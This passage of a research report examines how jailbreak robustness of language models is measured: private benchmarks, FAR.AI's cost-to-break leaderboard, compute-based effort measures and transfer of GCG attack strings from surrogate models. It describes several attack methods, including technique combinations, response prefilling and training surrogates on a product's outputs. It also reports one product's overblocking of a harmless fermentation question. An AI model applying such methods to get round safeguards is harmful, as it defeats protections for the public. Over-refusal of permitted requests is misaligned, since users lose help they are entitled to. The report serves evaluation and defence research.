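MLCommons reported that mistake itself and worked out how much it could matter. Suppose the affected model gave unsafe responses to a share $R$ of prompts across 11 equally common attacks. Even if the faulty attack had worked every time, removing it would lower the rate by only

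$$R - \frac{11R - 1}{10} = \frac{1 - R}{10}$$

If $R$ were 30%, for example, it could fall by at most 7 points. Maple and colleagues say that removing the attack would not change the model's grade, but outsiders can check only the algebra, not the attack itself.

### Showing the test to the provider

Testing a closed model means sending the hidden prompts to its provider. A developer who sees a leaked maths question must still find the answer, but a jailbreak prompt is itself the attack, and the provider can see from the response whether it worked. MLCommons warns that test prompts recorded by a provider can easily end up in later training data unintentionally.

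MLCommons left closed models out of version 1.0 for two reasons. It can control who keeps the data only with open-weight models, and a provider's terms of service may forbid adversarial testing. Even with open-weight models, the prompts went to the company that hosted the eight models, so MLCommons still had to rely on that company's handling of them.

Leaving out closed models makes the benchmark much less useful. It is meant to help buyers choose between models, but it cannot help a buyer choosing between GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. Maple and colleagues plan to add closed models in a later version, and will then face the same exposure that Gray Swan already accepts.

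It is hard to know how much harm exposure does. Scale acknowledges that three models its staff had practised on might have been trained on the staff's earlier attacks, which could have made those models look safer. A test keeper could look for this effect by writing two similar sets of attacks and sending only one to the provider. If the next version of the model resists that set much better than the other, the provider has probably learned from the attacks it received.

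### Controlled review, limited runs and retention agreements

Supporters of private tests have three main replies to these problems. The first, on outside checking, is that a few trusted reviewers can inspect what the public can't. MLCommons keeps every prompt, response, human label and score for authorised auditors and researchers. So far, one of its own member organisations has reviewed the attack code. A reviewer with no stake in the results would be more convincing, especially if it could draw a random sample of prompts and publish its findings. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues for a sealed exam for models, but still counts closed benchmarks among the formats that leave gaps when people need high assurance.

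A keeper can also limit how much each run reveals. Developers who take the official AILuminate test receive grades but no record of individual prompts. The jailbreak benchmark grades each model mainly by comparing its unsafe rate with that of a fixed reference model. "Good", for example, covers rates from half to one and a half times the reference rate. A developer choosing the best of 20 versions would gain nothing from small chance differences unless a version was near a grade boundary.

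MLCommons weakens this protection by offering an online practice test that uses the same private judge. It says it wants to balance fair notice to developers against timely testing. Practice runs help developers fix real problems, but could also help them learn patterns in the judge's scoring without seeing an official prompt.

A provider can reduce exposure by agreeing not to store the test prompts or train on them. The organisers of ARC-AGI take similar precautions with a "semi-private" set of puzzles. They allow it to run on servers they don't control, but take steps to stop developers from logging or viewing it. They also keep a separate private set, which is still usable if the semi-private one leaks.

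Outsiders can't easily check whether a provider has kept such a promise. If the provider normally detects misuse by reviewing stored conversations, a strict agreement could also disable that safeguard during the test.

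## The case for measuring what a break costs

A test, whether public or private, stops separating models once they all score close to 0% or 100%. At that point, some researchers would instead measure how much time, money or computation an attacker needs to get past a model's safeguards, because a model that takes a month to break is safer than one that takes a minute.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that complies with a harmful request immediately and another that refuses nine times before complying. A benchmark that allows ten tries would score both at 100%. Security engineers have long used a finer measure, the work factor, which is the computation an attacker needs to break a system. Time can serve the same purpose. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every frontier model,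 but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months.

A score of 0% doesn't show how hard the tester tried. A tester who gave up after spending $50 would report the same result as one who gave up after spending $50,000.

### FAR.AI's test of four closed models

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that puts a dollar figure on the effort needed to break a model. It argues in its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that "every frontier AI model has a price to break."

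For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 known jailbreak techniques. Twenty-three are ways to present a harmful request, and the other 44 are additions such as personas, encodings and follow-up messages. Most came from papers, code repositories and online forums, but the team rewrote them because providers patch widely shared text. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 combinations picked at random and 500 picked by one experienced red-teamer, all of them static attacks.

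The 360 harmful requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half ask for dangerous technical details without stating a purpose, and half make the harmful intent obvious. Running every combination on every request would take 540,000 attacks per model, so the team filtered the combinations separately for each model and domain:

1. Try each combination on 8 requests from the domain, and keep it if at least half succeed.
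2. Try the survivors on 24 new requests, and again keep those that succeed on at least half.
3. Try the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain. Any that succeed on at least 75% count as universal jailbreaks.

A language model judged whether each response complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful information on a checklist. It agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 responses. It mislabeled 2.3% of safe responses as harmful, but it missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. Because of these misses, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to meet the 75% standard.

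Timm and colleagues accept that they may have missed some jailbreaks, but say this does not affect comparisons between models. There is little evidence for this claim about the strongest models, because the human-labelled sample contained no successful jailbreaks of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models. The sample therefore can't be used to estimate how often the judge would miss one.

### Two models broke and two held

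| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 (estimated) |

The $58 and $278 figures are the team's spending on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A jailbreak counts if it is universal in at least one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates this result in saying that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain. None of the 1,500 combinations was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

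The attacks made a difference, since the models rarely complied with plain requests. When the team sent each of the 360 plain requests ten times, Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Fable 5 with none.

Timm and colleagues also tested Grok 4.3, the previous version. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had a similar number or more, and the random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 overall. The developer had apparently strengthened only the biology safeguards, which a single average for the whole model could hide.

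FAR.AI uses the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a model to withstand known or easily discovered versions of them in these domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both fail it. A model that fails lacks defences that other companies already use, though meeting the standard does not make a model secure.

### What zero successes in 1,000 trials can show

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the models, so it could not divide its spending by the number found. It used a statistical bound instead.

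Suppose a share $p$ of all possible combinations would work. The chance that 1,000 independent random trials all fail is

$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

Zero successes in 1,000 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The upper limit after $n$ trials with no successes is roughly $3/n$. In a pool of more than 100 million combinations, 0.3% would be at least 300,000 working jailbreaks.

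Suppose each trial costs $10. If at most 0.3% of combinations work, an attacker who picks at random needs at least 334 trials on average, which cost $3,340, about a third of the $10,000 the tester spent. This bound applies only to the average attacker. At a rate of 0.3%, about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100 trials, for $1,000 or less.

The bound also depends on the tester's budget. A tester who ran 3,000 trials without success could triple it to about $10,000, even though the model was the same. "Above $14,000" therefore describes how much searching FAR.AI did without finding anything, and is not an estimate of what it costs to break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

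### The cost formula

Dividing spending by successes gives the average cost of finding many jailbreaks, but an attacker may need only one. An appendix to the report therefore estimates the cost of finding the first. It imagines an attacker who screens each combination on a few requests and runs a longer test on those that pass. With slightly simplified symbols, the formula is

$$\text{cost} = \bar{c} \times \left[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K_2 - K_1)\right] \times \frac{n}{\sum_v s_v q_v} \times r$$

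- $\bar{c}$ is the average price of one attempt, based on the provider's charges.
- The bracket gives the average number of attempts per combination. The screen takes $K_1 = 8$ attempts, and the full test takes $K_2 = 103$ in total. An average share $\bar{s}$ of combinations passes the screen.
- The fraction gives the number of combinations the attacker has to go through. There are $n$ in the pool, and combination $v$ has a chance $s_v$ of passing the screen and $q_v$ of passing the full test.
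- $r$ is a correction for similarity. It is 1 if the successful combinations have nothing in common, and rises as they share more techniques.

The full test needs 103 attempts because the team wanted an 80% chance of recognising a jailbreak that works 85% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time. A real attacker may need much less evidence that a jailbreak works.

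In an invented example, each attempt costs $0.05 and 10% of 1,000 combinations pass the screen. The chances of passing both tests, summed across the combinations, come to 20, and $r$ is 1.5. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination and goes through 50 combinations, so the cost is $0.05 \times 17.5 \times 50 \times 1.5$, or about $66. Without the screen, it would be about $386.

The similarity correction is questionable. An attacker who picks at random needs the same number of tries to find one of 20 working combinations whether or not the 20 resemble each other. Similarity matters more to the provider, who might be able to block 20 similar combinations with one patch.

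With the formula, the costs for the two weaker models are:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Above $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Above $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

Cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke, but with FAR.AI's simpler method it was the cheapest, at $24. So the choice of method can reverse the order of the domains. The order of the models is more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the screen, the median cost ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to about $3,300 for Gemini, but Grok was always cheaper to break.

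When no attack succeeds, the sum in the formula falls towards zero and the cost rises towards infinity. The team then replaces the sum with about 3, for the reason given in the 1,000-trial example. The resulting bound of $14,200 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the formula, because it is the same for all four models, although their prices differ, and the same with or without the screen. If almost nothing passed the screen, an attacker would make about 8 attempts per combination instead of 103, and the bound would fall to roughly $1,100. That is still higher than any of the figures for Grok or Gemini, so the ranking would not change, but the gap would be far less than a hundredfold.

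### Computation instead of dollars

A dollar figure changes whenever a provider changes its prices. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Running a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ operations. They add up the operations used by the target, the judge and any attacker model, and plot the share of requests broken against the total. They also report how much computation an attack needs to break half the requests.

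They tested ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, using HarmBench and JailbreakBench requests and allowing ten queries per request. These are some of the HarmBench results:

| Model | Attack | Success within ten queries | Trillions of operations to break half the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | Templates | 100% | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | Gradient search (GCG) | 100% | 59.3 |
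| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Templates | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Templates | 94% | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | Templates | 86% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | Templates | 83% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Gradient search (GCG) | 36% | Never reached half |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | Gradient search (GCG) | 67% | 189.0 |

The first two rows support the case for measuring effort. Both attacks always succeeded, but one needed more than six times as much computation as the other. Templates had similar success rates against the two Qwen2.5 models, although the larger model took nearly three times as much computation to break.

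However, a model that takes more effort to break is not always more resistant. With gradient search, breaking half the requests took 20 times as much computation on Qwen2.5 7B as on the 0.5B version. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each attack step takes roughly 15 times as much computation. Most of the increase probably comes from the model's size rather than better safeguards.

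The method also needs the target's parameter count, which the developers of closed models rarely publish. For those models, the provider's bill is a more practical measure, despite its faults.

### The price depends on the toolkit

FAR.AI's dollar figures leave out the work of collecting 67 techniques and writing software to combine them. They also leave out the time of the expert, whose choices would have made the search far more efficient. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. An attacker with no toolkit would probably pay more than the published price, and an expert with the same toolkit would pay less.

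FAR.AI accepts this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which says the figures show how hard an attack is to find, not its market price. Timm and colleagues defend the figures as a relative comparison, citing their finding that the random and expert searches gave closely matching results about which domains were weakest on Grok and Gemini.

That is good evidence that the comparison does not depend on one way of combining the techniques. But both searches used the same 67 techniques, and a different set could change the ranking. In experiments by Ehghaghi and colleagues, Qwen3 4B took slightly more effort to break with templates after extra safety training, but much less with gradient search. A benchmark that used only templates would therefore have ranked the two versions in the opposite order from one that used only gradient search.

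### Missing adaptive attacks

The leaderboard also leaves out adaptive attacks. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, that the test is meant as a minimum any model should pass and that adaptive attacks would cost more to run. Timm and colleagues say a search against the live model would be affordable for a few requests but not for 1,500 combinations on the full set. They plan to add such attacks later.

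These are good reasons for a minimum standard. A model that breaks under static attacks has failed, regardless of what an adaptive attacker could do. But leaving out adaptive attacks makes high prices much less informative than low ones. In Franco's study, an adaptive search broke Fable 5 far more often than static attacks did, although the search attacked only single requests, which is easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

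Gleave said that a determined expert can still find universal jailbreaks in the strongest models, and that doing so takes FAR.AI weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour, three weeks of full-time work would cost $12,000 before any charges from the provider.

Static attacks also leave the strongest models tied. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, so its price can't show whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are any better than the models they replaced. The same problem will affect their successors. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a test that already gives Sol a perfect result can't confirm this. Gray Swan's private tests still give success rates above zero for newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. An ordinary success rate from a stronger set of attacks can therefore be more informative than a price from a weaker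 one.

### When AI gets cheaper

The cost formula makes the estimated cost of a break proportional to the price of an attempt. If a provider halves its prices, the estimated cost of breaking its model also halves, even though the safeguards haven't changed. Response length also matters because providers charge by the token. Failed attempts cost less when a model refuses in one sentence than when it refuses at length.

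Counting operations removes the effect of price changes, but better attackers can still lower the count. A newer attacker model might find a jailbreak in fewer tries, or write equally good attacks with less computation.

FAR.AI plans to keep the test current by adding new models as they come out and revising the attacks and the standard as techniques improve. Gleave also expects attackers to spend more as models become more capable, because a successful jailbreak will be worth more to them. If so, a price that deters attackers today may be too low next year.

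Publishing the parts of the price separately would help. The random search tried an average of 16 combinations per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and would need at least 334 on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't change when a provider cuts its prices, though they still depend on the toolkit.

### What a price leaves out

Two jailbreaks that cost the same can do very different amounts of harm. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by what they let an attacker do, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. The 75% threshold in FAR.AI's test partly covers how widely a jailbreak works. The test checks that responses are detailed and relevant, but not that they are correct. Gleave mentioned one study in which jailbreaking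 cut a model's accuracy by up to 92%, and a more recent one that found almost no loss in newer models. FAR.AI plans to measure accuracy in later versions of the test.

The threshold excludes some dangerous attacks. Gleave said on Cognitive Revolution that researchers may pay too much attention to universal jailbreaks, since an attacker might need the answer to only one crucial question. He added that having to find a new jailbreak for every question deters many attackers.

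The price also leaves out the risk of being caught. A provider may ban an account that keeps sending harmful requests, or patch a jailbreak soon after someone starts using it. Gleave considers bans a weak defence for now because attackers can easily buy new accounts. He suggests requiring a deposit of perhaps $500, which a banned user would lose. For an attacker who expected to spend $58 on Grok, losing one deposit would raise the cost almost tenfold.

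A provider can also raise the cost of a break by blocking more harmless requests. Fable 5's interface blocked all of FAR.AI's plain requests before the model could respond. Gleave said it also treated his question about how sake is fermented as a biology risk and switched him to a weaker model. The leaderboard can't detect this kind of overblocking because all 360 of its requests are harmful, whereas JailbreakBench also includes harmless counterparts.

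The leaderboard's first version had no open-weight models because FAR.AI was still working out a fair standard for them. Gleave said his team had never needed more than a few hours to break one. In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests. When they started the model's response with a short fixed text, it complied with up to 99.4%.

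## Whether an attack built on one model reveals another's weakness

The five views differ partly on facts, including how much a transfer attack can show. Supporters of open testing hope that studying open-weight models will teach them about closed ones. Jailbreak Distillation depends on attacks carrying over from small models to larger ones. If attacks transfer reliably, outsiders can learn a lot about a closed model with few resources. If they don't, a closed model can withstand transferred attacks and still be easy to break.

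### Why testers build attacks on other models

Some attacks, such as the GCG string search, need a model's weights, so outsiders can't run them directly on a closed model. They can instead build the attack on a surrogate, a stand-in model whose weights are available. This also avoids account suspensions while they develop the attack, keeps the provider from seeing it until it is finished, and gives them one set of prompts to send to every model.

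*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (October 2025) held that no black-box method could produce universal jailbreaks for large frontier models, so attackers would have to build them on open-weight surrogates and transfer them to the frontier models. That is no longer true, at least by FAR.AI's definition of universal. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by trying combinations of techniques on the products themselves. Testers still use surrogates but depend on them less.

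Transfer is informative only if the target has safeguards to break. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt built on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that also got an unsafe response from the 125-million-parameter OPT-125M. But OPT-125M is a text predictor without refusal training, so it might well have responded the same way to the request without the attack. A transfer test, like any other robustness test, therefore needs to include a run of the request without the attack.

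### Why transfer success is only a lower bound

Let $A$ be all the attacks that the threat model allows, and let $S$ be the transferred attacks the tester actually tries. As before, $s(a, x)$ is 1 if attack $a$ works on request $x$ and 0 if it fails. For $n$ requests put to the target model,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \max_{a \in S} s(a, x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \max_{a \in A} s(a, x)$$

The left side is the share of requests that at least one transferred attack breaks, and the right side is the share that the best available attack would break. Every attack in $S$ is also in $A$, so the right side can't be smaller.

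If the left side is 60%, an attacker can break at least 60% of these requests. If it is 0%, the right side could still be anything from 0% to 100%, and only an upper bound could narrow that range. For image classifiers, mathematical proofs of robustness can provide an upper bound, but Schwinn and colleagues note that most of these methods could not handle large datasets or needed far more computation. Even when they worked, they left a wide gap between the success rate attacks had reached and the proven upper bound. The size of language models and the variety of possible text make the problem worse.

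The lower bound also depends on the judge. If the judge marks harmless responses as harmful, the measured rate can be higher than the true one.

A failed transfer does carry some information, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose a tester thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is weak, meaning that some affordable attack would break it. Suppose also that the transferred set would break a weak model with probability $q$ and would never break a strong one. If the set fails, the chance that the model is weak becomes

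$$\frac{0.8(1-q)}{0.8(1-q) + 0.2}$$

With $q = 0.3$, that is 74%, so the tester has learned very little. With $q = 0.95$, it is 17%, and the failure is good evidence of robustness. A failed attack is therefore stronger evidence of robustness when attacks of that kind transfer more reliably to weak models.

### From Vicuna to GPT-4

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced GCG and showed that its strings could transfer to commercial products. Zou and colleagues built two strings on two sizes of the open-weight model Vicuna, using 25 harmful requests. For a third string, they added two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight model. They tried the strings on 388 new requests.

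| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two strings built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| String built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one string works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

(The last row also counts a longer string made by joining the three together. PaLM 2, a Google model, got eight tries per prompt.)

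The Claude 1 column shows that a failed transfer can be misleading. A tester who used only the Vicuna strings would have recorded a 2.6% attack success rate and might have called the model robust. Adding Guanaco to the surrogates raised the rate to 37.6% with no change to Claude 1.

GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable than the strings' 86.6% success rate suggests. When one member of the team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the strings had failed, nearly all of them worked. The strings succeeded about 2% of the time on Claude 2, but the team got some harmful responses from it by preparing the conversation by hand.

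During a 500-step search, the string's success on the closed models rose for the first half and then began to fall, even as the string fitted the surrogates, Vicuna and Guanaco, slightly better. The later steps were probably fitting it to quirks of those two models that other models lack.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy found that these triggers often fail to transfer to other models. Transfer seems to be worst to models with heavy safety training, especially training on preferences between responses. In the same year, Chao and colleagues' strings, which also came from Vicuna, worked on GPT-4 only 4% of the time, although with different requests and a different judge.

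These results are consistent with those from 2023. Zou and colleagues showed that transfer can reveal serious weaknesses in closed models, but their strings nearly always failed on Claude 2. The later work shows that a tester can't rely on transfer, so $q$ may be low for this kind of attack.

### Training lineage and shared representations

Zou and colleagues suspected that their strings did well on GPT-3.5 partly because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's responses, making it something like a copy of GPT-3.5. In image research, attacks transfer much better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. The team therefore warned that the lower success rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 might not mean those models were more robust.

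Researchers proposed training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether attacks built on the copies worked better. They did try attack strings built on Llama models trained on Claude's responses, and these had the highest average success across a group of black-box models. But that average doesn't show whether the strings worked better on Claude in particular.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the idea more directly. They began with 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and sampled ten responses from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. They measured an attack's strength on the source model by its average score from the judge, and counted it as successful on the target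 model if at least one of the ten responses scored above a threshold.

They also measured whether two models represent text in similar ways. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represents most similarly, and then compared the lists from the two models:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{neighbour pairs found in both models}}{\text{neighbour pairs found in either model}}$$

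When two models were very similar, an attack's strength on one always predicted well whether it would work on the other. When they were less similar, it predicted this well only in some cases. The link between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This score measures how well an attack's strength on the source predicts which attacks work on the target, not how many do. A target that resisted 99% of the attacks could still have a high score if the few that succeeded were the strongest on the source. Similar models also tend to come from the same developer, so shared safety training may explain part of the pattern.

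The team's second experiment avoids some of these problems. They trained one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, on 52,000 harmless instructions. To keep the student's safeguards intact, they mixed in its own refusals of harmful requests. The student never saw how the teacher responded to a harmful request. They did this for three teacher-student pairs from different families, the largest being Gemma 2 27B as teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as student.

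Similarity rose in all three pairs, from 0.28 to 0.42 in the largest. Known jailbreaks that were strong on the trained student worked better on the teacher than those that were strong on the original student. New GCG strings also transferred better when they were built on the trained student. This is good evidence for Zou and colleagues' suspicion, because the students became better surrogates after learning only from harmless responses.

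A tester might use the same method on a closed product by collecting its harmless responses and training a surrogate on them, if the provider's terms allow it. The tester could then build the attack without sending the provider a stream of harmful requests. But Angell and colleagues used only open-weight teachers, so their study doesn't show how well the method works on a commercial product with filters.

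### Pushing a model away from refusal

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked inside the models for explanations of why adversarial suffixes transfer. For each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, they built 100 GCG suffixes on each of four open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters.

Their analysis uses what researchers call the refusal direction, written $v$. It is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and its average on harmless ones. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppresses refusals of harmful ones. If $a$ is the activity for a request alone and $a'$ the activity once the string is attached, the string's push away from refusal is

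$$\text{push} = \langle a, v\rangle - \langle a', v\rangle$$

where the brackets measure how far the activity points in the refusal direction. Strings with a bigger push transferred better. Requests that pointed less towards refusal in the first place were easier to break. Similarity in meaning between the old and new requests mattered little, accounting for less than 5% of the variation in success on any of the models.

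Most of this analysis concerns reusing a string across requests to the same model, but Ball and colleagues also compared transfer between Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Strings built on Llama, which was harder to break, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's strings did on Llama. If this holds more widely, testers should build attacks on the most robust surrogate they can get, and a failed transfer from an easy surrogate such as Vicuna is especially weak evidence that the target is robust. But one pair of small models is limited evidence for a general rule, and Angell and colleagues' correlations can't confirm it because they average the two directions of transfer for each pair.

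### Relative capability

A surrogate can be much less capable than its target. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which about half of a set of very short prompts built on GPT-2 also worked on the far larger davinci-002. More recently, Zhang and colleagues chose prompts using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and those prompts worked on GPT-4o and o1 more than 60% of the time.

Differences in capability can also hinder transfer. A small surrogate may fail to follow a complicated attack, and two targets may respond differently to the same attack. When Zou and colleagues joined their three strings into one, success on GPT-3.5 rose from 47.4% with the best single string to 79.6%. On GPT-4, the longer string lowered the success rate, partly because GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the input and responded with a request for clarification.

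None of these studies varied capability while keeping the training data and safeguards the same, so the evidence for lineage and shared representations is stronger than the evidence for any rule about the surrogate's size.

### Exact wording and the mechanism behind it

A jailbreak consists of a particular text and the mechanism that makes it work, such as a false claim of authority. The mechanism can work on another model even if the exact text fails. Timm and colleagues relied on this when they assembled FAR.AI's 67 techniques. They expected exact copies of public prompts to do badly because providers patch them, so they used published jailbreaks as "a supply of mechanisms" and wrote new versions.

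They did not compare the original prompts with the rewritten ones, so their reason for rewriting is still an assumption. Attack mechanisms do not always transfer between models either. In their tests, combinations of the rewritten techniques produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 but none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two months earlier, FAR.AI had found an attack that needed no rewriting. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every plain request. The team then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on 100% of the requests.

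The old jailbreak took about 15 minutes of effort. The team also developed two new attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The new attacks could hardly have revealed more weakness on these requests, because the old one had already succeeded on all of them.

The close relationship between the two models probably helped the attack transfer, since a successor may share much of its predecessor's training. Struppek and colleagues couldn't tell whether DeepSeek had tried to fix the weakness and failed or had never tried. They ran the test through DeepSeek's own interface, where the company could have added a filter for a text that was already public.

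OpenAI seems to have reacted differently to the strings in the JailbreakBench archive, whose success rate on GPT-3.5 fell to about 5% after their release. Whether an attack's exact wording still works after release depends on the provider as well as on the attack.

### The surrogate fallacy

People also make the opposite mistake of assuming, without checking, that a result will transfer. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) calls this the surrogate fallacy, which means testing a few particular models and drawing conclusions about others, often larger ones, or about language models in general.

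They reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, with two reviewers for each. They found the fallacy in 34 (47%). It was present throughout 14 papers, in part of another 19, and likely in one. Only five of the 34 discussed the problem. Nearly half of the 72 papers used language models for other security work, such as finding software flaws, so the 47% isn't an estimate for jailbreak research alone.

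Even a compressed copy of a model can be a poor surrogate for the original. Many people run compressed copies of open-weight models to save memory, storing each weight with fewer bits. Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key to protect and made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each copy, using 16 kinds of attack. Two uncompressed copies of Code Llama 7B, obtained from different sources, leaked the key in 18.2% and 19.4% of attempts. For the 4-bit copies from the same two sources, the rates were 15.5% and 58.2%. A tester who used the second 4-bit copy to judge the original model would have greatly overestimated its weakness.

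Evertz and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to the models they tested, unless they tested a varied and representative set. Transfer attacks can still follow this advice. Zou and colleagues sent their strings to GPT-4 and counted the harmful responses, so they tested their claim about GPT-4 directly. They would have committed the fallacy if they had tested only Vicuna and assumed GPT-4 was just as weak.

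The fallacy can also make a model look safer than it is. A new defence that stops GCG on a small open-weight model may not protect a large commercial model, because the attacks that work best on the large model may be ones that the small model could never follow.

### Finding out why an attack stopped transferring

Zou and colleagues warned the companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. When a transferred attack succeeds less often, the provider may have blocked the exact text, added a filter for that kind of attack or made the model more robust overall. The provider may also have replaced the underlying model with one less like the surrogate, in which case the attack would stop working even if nobody had improved the safeguards.

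A tester can separate most of these explanations by running three kinds of attack on the same requests with the same judge:

1. The old strings, exactly as before.
2. Fresh strings of the same kind, built by the same method on the same surrogate, which the provider has never seen.
3. An adaptive search on the target itself, which can use ordinary language and isn't limited to strings of this kind.

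In an invented example, the tester has 200 harmful requests and gets these success rates before the update and under three possible explanations:

| Situation | Old strings | Fresh strings | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50% | 50% | 85% |
| The provider blocked the old text | 4% | 48% | 84% |
| The provider blocked this kind of string | 4% | 6% | 83% |
| The model became more robust | 4% | 6% | 25% |

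The old strings score 4% in all three cases, so that score can't distinguish the cases. The fresh strings reveal a patch that covers only the old text. The adaptive search shows whether the protection extends beyond this kind of string.

The pattern in the third row has occurred in practice. One of JailbreakBench's public filters stopped nearly all the GCG strings on Vicuna but not a popular handwritten jailbreak. The model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG remained almost as vulnerable to an adaptive attack.

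A change of underlying model would also produce the results in the third row, because strings built on the old surrogate would fail while the adaptive search still worked. To check, the tester could train a new surrogate on the updated product's harmless responses, as Angell and colleagues did with open-weight models, and build new strings on it. If the new strings work, the old surrogate had probably become a poor match for the product. If they also fail, a filter or narrow training is more likely.

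The way a request fails can also help show which part of the system blocked it. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat interface often produced no response, apparently because a filter had rejected the input before it reached the model. The API didn't seem to have that filter. Sending the same strings through both interfaces would give some idea of how much of the protection came from the filter.

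The comparison requires fresh strings that break the surrogate about as often as the old ones did. Otherwise, their failure on the target may only mean that they are weaker attacks. If the tester originally chose the old strings because they worked on the target, the fresh ones will look worse even if the target has not been updated.

For a closed model, the tester also has to run the adaptive search before the update, since the old version may not be available afterwards. Even then, a later result of 25% is only a lower bound, and a better search might succeed on most of the requests.

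## Whether results on closed systems can be reproduced

Comparing attacks before and after an update is useful only if the tester knows which system gave each response. With a closed product, outsiders often don't know, which is one reason some researchers prefer open models. But people who call a result reproducible can mean three different things:

- The same team can repeat the run on the same system and get about the same score.
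- Another team can carry out the same test and get about the same score.
- The conclusion still holds for a later version of the model.

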